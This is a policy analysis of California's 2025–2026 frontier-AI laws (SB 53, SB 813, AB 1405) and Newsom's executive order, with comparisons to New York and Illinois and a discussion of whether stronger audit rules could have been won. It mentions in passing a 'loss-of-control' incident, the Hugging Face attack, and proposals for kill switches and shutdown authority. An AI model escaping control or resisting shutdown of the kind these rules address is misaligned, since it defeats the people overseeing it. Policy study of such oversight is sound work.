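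Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of auditors. From 2029, only those on it may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep records for at least ten years. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI.

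Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so they do not restore the audit requirement that SB 53 lost. Legislators stated expressly in SB 813 that audits are not required, as the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. The law gives companies only a mild incentive to have an audit, because it is relevant but not decisive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

The laws still lay some groundwork. TechNet had complained in Illinois about the lack of standards for auditors, and California will now develop criteria for choosing auditors. A developer that needs an auditor in Illinois could hire a firm that California recognises. Newsom was also willing to make audits compulsory in another area. The day after he signed SB 813, he signed a law requiring independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to another analysis on Mondaq.

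SB 813 did not grow out of SB 53. In its 2025 form, it would have shielded developers from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage if a private body had certified their systems. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

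By July 2026 the bill no longer included the shield. Fathom still sponsored it, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. That version would have set up a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The final law has no commission, and an existing agency decides who qualifies as a verifier.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward the work on both laws. The state must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

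The order also asked state agencies and outside experts to consider four changes to the law, which Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists:

- placing verifiers inside frontier companies to carry out regular audits
- having verifiers check the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" that verifiers would test regularly
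- making loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable

The order imposed none of these on companies. Two of the ideas resemble parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which required audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

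Newsom released the experts' recommendations on 18 November. The four experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. On several subjects they went beyond SB 1047, as the accounts in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) show:

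| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual compliance audit | Companies disclose any they use | Compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | Each company sets its own | State sets minimum standards |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do it | No duty | Developer must show it can, and the state can order it in an emergency |
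| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Using AI to develop AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | State can limit it |

The experts also proposed to fix two other weaknesses in SB 53 by protecting contractors and former employees who blow the whistle, and by funding CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors.

They suggested that the state might assign auditors to companies, which would address a known problem. A staff member at METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

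Governor Hochul said on 21 September that New York could investigate safeguards such as a kill switch, but this does not commit her to any action (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's new AI oversight office, DIGIT, will recommend changes to the RAISE Act, but its power to add requirements mostly concerns information, so a compulsory kill switch would probably need a new law.

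### Signs of a ceiling

SB 53 does not stop any state from passing a stronger law, as Illinois has shown. The evidence that it limits later laws is political. Kudon treated the shared framework as a limit when he objected to the Illinois audit, and Hochul had used SB 53 in much the same way in her first offer on the RAISE Act.

A federal law could make the template a binding maximum, as the original FRONTIER Act might have done by barring new state duties. Newsom has instead used SB 53 to argue for a national minimum, saying California's policy "should be the national baseline", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

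Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires equivalent audits. A federal copy of SB 53 would not qualify, because SB 53 does not require such audits. Congress could still override the Illinois act.

The White House offered a different alternative to state law. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Opponents of state regulation can now argue that companies have already agreed to audits, but nobody can sue a company that drops the promise. California could enforce part of the accord only if a company wrote the same promise into its SB 53 framework.

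The clearest sign of lock-in is that New York and Illinois both copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. California accepted a weakness in that definition in the last days of its 2025 session, and now three legislatures would each have to correct it.

### Did the statutes or the incidents lead to the new measures?

The Hugging Face break-in could not have caused the Illinois law, which both houses passed in May 2026 and Pritzker signed before the break-in became public. The bill's text came largely from the California and New York laws, and OpenAI supported it partly because it matched them. This is the best evidence that SB 53 was a first step toward stronger laws.

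This does not prove that the narrow laws led to stronger ones, because models were also becoming more capable. Didech cited Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public. Wisor testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Wisor's testimony partly supports the argument that disclosure helps legislators, but companies were publishing such findings before SB 53 required it.

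SB 813 fits neither explanation well. It began separately from SB 53 and, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*, passed the Senate on 27 January 2026, months before the break-in. That vote was 31–7. On 30 August, after the incidents, the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate agreed to the final version 37–0. The incidents may have won over some senators, but the removal of the commission may have done so too.

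The incidents were clearly the more important cause of Newsom's order. The announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, and one of the four proposals named it. Newsom convened a new panel and gave it two months, rather than wait for the Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53, due by 1 January 2027. The incidents were not the only pressure on him, since he was also preparing for a likely presidential run and AI executives were themselves asking for regulation.

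Two of the governor's proposals still depended on SB 53. One would have verifiers check the frameworks the law requires, and the other would widen its definition of a critical safety incident. His other two proposals, the kill switch and the verifiers inside companies, did not depend on it. If SB 53 had worked as its supporters hoped, confidential reports to the state might have prompted the new rules. In his announcements, the governor instead cited incidents that were already public.

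As of early December 2026, the Illinois audit was the only new duty on frontier developers in these measures that clearly went beyond SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and it would not begin until 2028. California's recommendations still needed legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That promise does not include compulsory independent testing, the recommendation closest to the audit requirement dropped from SB 53.

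## Whether more could have been won in 2025

Newsom signed SB 53 without an audit requirement in September 2025, and a year later he asked state agencies to consider mandatory audits. Perhaps the sponsors could have kept more of the bill's July 2025 text. Nobody knows what Newsom would have done with a stronger bill, so any answer rests on what the participants said and how he treated similar bills.

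### The governor's signature

The argument that the concessions were necessary starts with SB 1047, which required annual audits. The Legislature passed it but Newsom vetoed it, so the sponsors' main problem in 2025 was getting him to sign a bill.

Safety advocates could not count on the California Legislature to override a veto, which it almost never does. SB 53 passed with more than the two-thirds of each house that an override requires (54 of 80 members in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate), but legislators who backed a mild bill might not have backed a stronger one against a governor of their own party.

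The Legislature still had some say over the bill's content. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee's vote on 29 August could defeat Wiener's effort for a second year. The committee deliberates in secret, but Transformer reported within about a week of the vote that the audits had been removed, so the committee probably cut them before the wider rewrite of 5 September. Legislative leaders may have wanted them out, or the governor's office may have asked for the change.

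### What Newsom's office asked for

Newsom's office clearly took part in the bargaining. Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Wiener had consulted both the technology industry and the Newsom administration. After the signing, Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her group had worked with Newsom too.

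No published account seems to say which changes Newsom's office requested. Wiener came closest on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), when he described the fight over which agency would administer the law. He said interest groups have favourites and agencies try to avoid the work. Cal OES is part of the governor's administration, so Newsom's staff almost certainly had a say in giving it the incident reports, but that does not show who narrowed the list of incidents the agency would receive.

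Companies influenced at least two of the other changes. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, reported that the lighter duties for companies with less than $500 million in revenue came partly at the industry's request. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies had also pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers who might reveal trade secrets or damage a company's reputation. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, he said Encode took those concerns seriously and worried about protecting too many people. Encode may therefore have partly agreed with narrowing the protection.

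The companies' wishes could still have mattered to Newsom. On 24 September he said of an unnamed AI bill on his desk, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." If he judged the bill partly by how strongly companies objected, Wiener could make a signature more likely by satisfying them, even if the governor's office never asked for a particular cut.

### The risk of a second veto

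Newsom had not commented publicly on SB 53 when the Legislature passed it (Ha, 2025, *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*). He spoke eleven days later, making the remark about industry and adding that the bill "strikes the right balance". His office would not confirm which bill he meant, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). Industry Insider described a last-ditch lobbying effort by technology groups with combined funding of more than $200 million.

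Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September. The remaining 25% included the chance that Newsom would sign it later, since he had until mid-October to decide. The estimate also appeared after the bill had lost its audits, so it is weak evidence about the July text's chances.

Newsom was still willing to veto AI bills. He signed eight that autumn and vetoed three, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. One of the three, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom called it too broad, even though lawsuits over chatbots had put him under pressure to sign.

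Governor Newsom's veto of AB 1064 suggests that he would also have rejected a bill that revived SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. The veto is weaker evidence that he would have rejected an audit requirement, because audits would not have stopped a company from releasing anything.

Newsom had political reasons both to veto the July text of SB 53 and to sign it. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". But the bill followed the report of Newsom's own Working Group, which had favoured outside checks on companies. If he had vetoed the July text over its audits, he would have had to explain why he was rejecting advice he had asked for.

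Newsom would therefore probably have vetoed another bill like SB 1047. He might also have vetoed the July text, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate the probability.

### What the late cuts gained

The case that the sponsors gave up too much is strongest for the cuts of August and September. In 2024, 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, according to San Francisco Public Press. Only six had registered against SB 53 before the late cuts, so dropping liability and the release ban seems to have already removed most of the organised opposition. The late cuts did not reduce the number of registered opponents, which rose to nine.

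Nathan Calvin of Encode said at the time that some opponents were "just never going to be happy". If so, there was little point in conceding more to them.

The cuts may have helped in less visible ways. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the last amendments, and Politico noted that the major AI companies did not publicly oppose it. A company that stayed neutral in public may have lobbied Newsom less in private. But Ball told Zeff that the final bill was a "victory for reasonable voices", which suggests that Wiener may have been able to cut less.

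Newsom had to accept or reject the whole bill, so the provisions cut from it should be judged together. He probably would not have vetoed the bill just because it protected contractors, but several provisions that he would have tolerated individually might together have led him to veto it.

The advocates also lost more from some cuts than from others. If keeping the audits would have raised the chance of a veto by, say, ten percentage points, the sponsors would have been risking the whole law, probably for at least a year, to protect a requirement that would not start until 2030. Legislators could restore the audits in any of the next four years and lose nothing. On those assumptions, giving up the audits was reasonable.

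The narrower definition of a critical safety incident is harder to defend. It applied from January 2026, when the law took effect, and New York and Illinois copied it. Under the broader July wording, OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The sponsors could not have foreseen that attack, but they knew that a report of stolen model weights is most useful before anyone is hurt. If they could have saved only one provision, it probably should have been the July definition.

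### How far New York's example applies

The talks in Albany are the closest thing to a test of whether the sponsors could have won more by holding out. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul treated her near-copy of SB 53 as her best offer. She improved it after legislators refused, so a governor's apparent final offer can be a bluff.

New York's legislators won a shorter deadline, a higher fine for repeat violations and a new office with rulemaking power, but they did not recover the deployment ban. If Wiener had won concessions of similar size, SB 53 might have kept a larger fine or the Attorney General's power to change which companies it covered. There is less reason to think he could have saved the audits, because the RAISE Act had lost its own before the legislature voted on it.

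The two states' procedures also gave legislators different chances to refuse the governor's demands. Bores and Gounardes had Hochul's text and could respond before she decided. Wiener could negotiate with Newsom's staff only until the last vote, after which Newsom had to accept or veto the bill as passed. If Wiener had refused a demand because he wrongly thought Newsom was bluffing, he would have learned of his mistake only when Newsom vetoed the bill.

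The New York legislators also had a fallback, since California's law already bound the large developers. No state had such a law before September 2025, so a veto of SB 53 would have left Wiener with no law to fall back on.

SB 53 also made it easier for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act. MultiState (2025) had predicted that Newsom's signature would give her political cover. New York's gains therefore depended partly on California's compromise, so they are poor evidence that the compromise was unnecessary.

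The governors had different interests as well. Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, where a state watchdog, the Little Hoover Commission, reported that the industry could add more than $400 billion to the economy by 2030. Hochul had less to fear from companies threatening to leave. President Trump's order against state AI laws also made a veto awkward for her, whereas Newsom had decided more than two months before it.

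New York's law suggests one missed opportunity, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. SB 1047 had given developers 72 hours, but the July 2025 text of SB 53 already gave them 15 days. The RAISE Act kept the 72-hour deadline, and OpenAI and Anthropic later welcomed its signing. California's sponsors may have given up the shorter deadline before anyone forced them to, although trade groups complained that even 15 days was too short.

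### Waiting for 2026

Wiener could also have held SB 53 over for a year, because California's two-year legislative session ran until August 2026. A stronger bill would then have reached Newsom weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. By then Anthropic's chief executive wanted rules that went beyond transparency, and OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53.

But nobody could have planned on the break-in, and waiting might not have been enough. Legislators introduced SB 813 in 2025 and sent it to Newsom after the break-in, yet the version he signed still made audits voluntary. SB 813 is only one bill and began with a different purpose, but it is the best available evidence of what a bill held over to 2026 could achieve.

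The main risk of waiting was that Congress would act first. The Senate had dropped its proposed moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but Newsom noted in September that Senator Ted Cruz was still pushing for one. If Congress had passed it, California might have had no frontier AI law in force for years.

An enacted law might have been safer than a bill still in committee, because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, might have left existing state duties in place. But the draft released a month earlier would not have done so.

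No federal freeze had passed by early December 2026, so one would not have blocked a law delayed by a year. But the sponsors could not have known that in September 2025, when they had to weigh a law they could probably get against a stronger one they might never get.

Without SB 53, the rest of 2026 would also have gone differently. Hochul based her rewrite of the RAISE Act on SB 53, and Illinois built its audit requirement on the California and New York laws. Legislators in New York and Illinois might otherwise have passed stronger laws or none at all.

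Several participants who told Mission Local in September 2026 that more should have happened sooner were talking about Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. Wiener said he believed the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Neither claim shows that the sponsors could have won more in 2025, because Newsom had already rejected SB 1047.

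### Wiener's remark about the next governor

In February 2026 Wiener predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast. The article paraphrases him, and he could have meant that Newsom had blocked the audits or only that little would change in Newsom's last year. Wiener had said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53.

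Newsom's later conduct suggests he had no fixed objection to audits. In September 2026 he signed a law requiring child-safety audits of companion chatbots and ordered work on regular audits of frontier companies. The break-in may have changed his mind, so they do not show what he would have accepted a year earlier. The audits in the July text would have started three years after he left office, which gave him less reason to fight them. Wiener's remark is weak evidence that Newsom demanded their removal.

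### Records that would settle the question

| Inference | Strength | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom would have vetoed another bill with SB 1047's liability and release ban | Fairly strong | His staff's written advice on SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| The July text faced a serious risk of a veto | Moderate | Comments his office sent Wiener in July and August 2025 |
| Newsom's office demanded the removal of the audits | Weak | Messages between his office, Wiener and the Appropriations Committee before 29 August |
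| The sponsors could have kept a broader definition of a critical safety incident | Moderate | Drafts exchanged before 5 September, showing who asked for the change |
| California could have bargained as New York did | Weak | Newsom's responses to any refusals, compared with Hochul's counter-offers |
| Waiting until 2026 would have produced a stronger law | Weak | Testimony from Newsom or his staff on when and why his view of audits changed |

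Some of these records exist but are not public. San Francisco Public Press asked the Legislature for documents that might show who had influenced the bill. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited an exemption that allows the Senate to withhold them but does not require it to.

The written records may be more useful than testimony. Wiener told the outlet on 17 September 2025, twelve days after the last amendments, that he could not recall many of the details.
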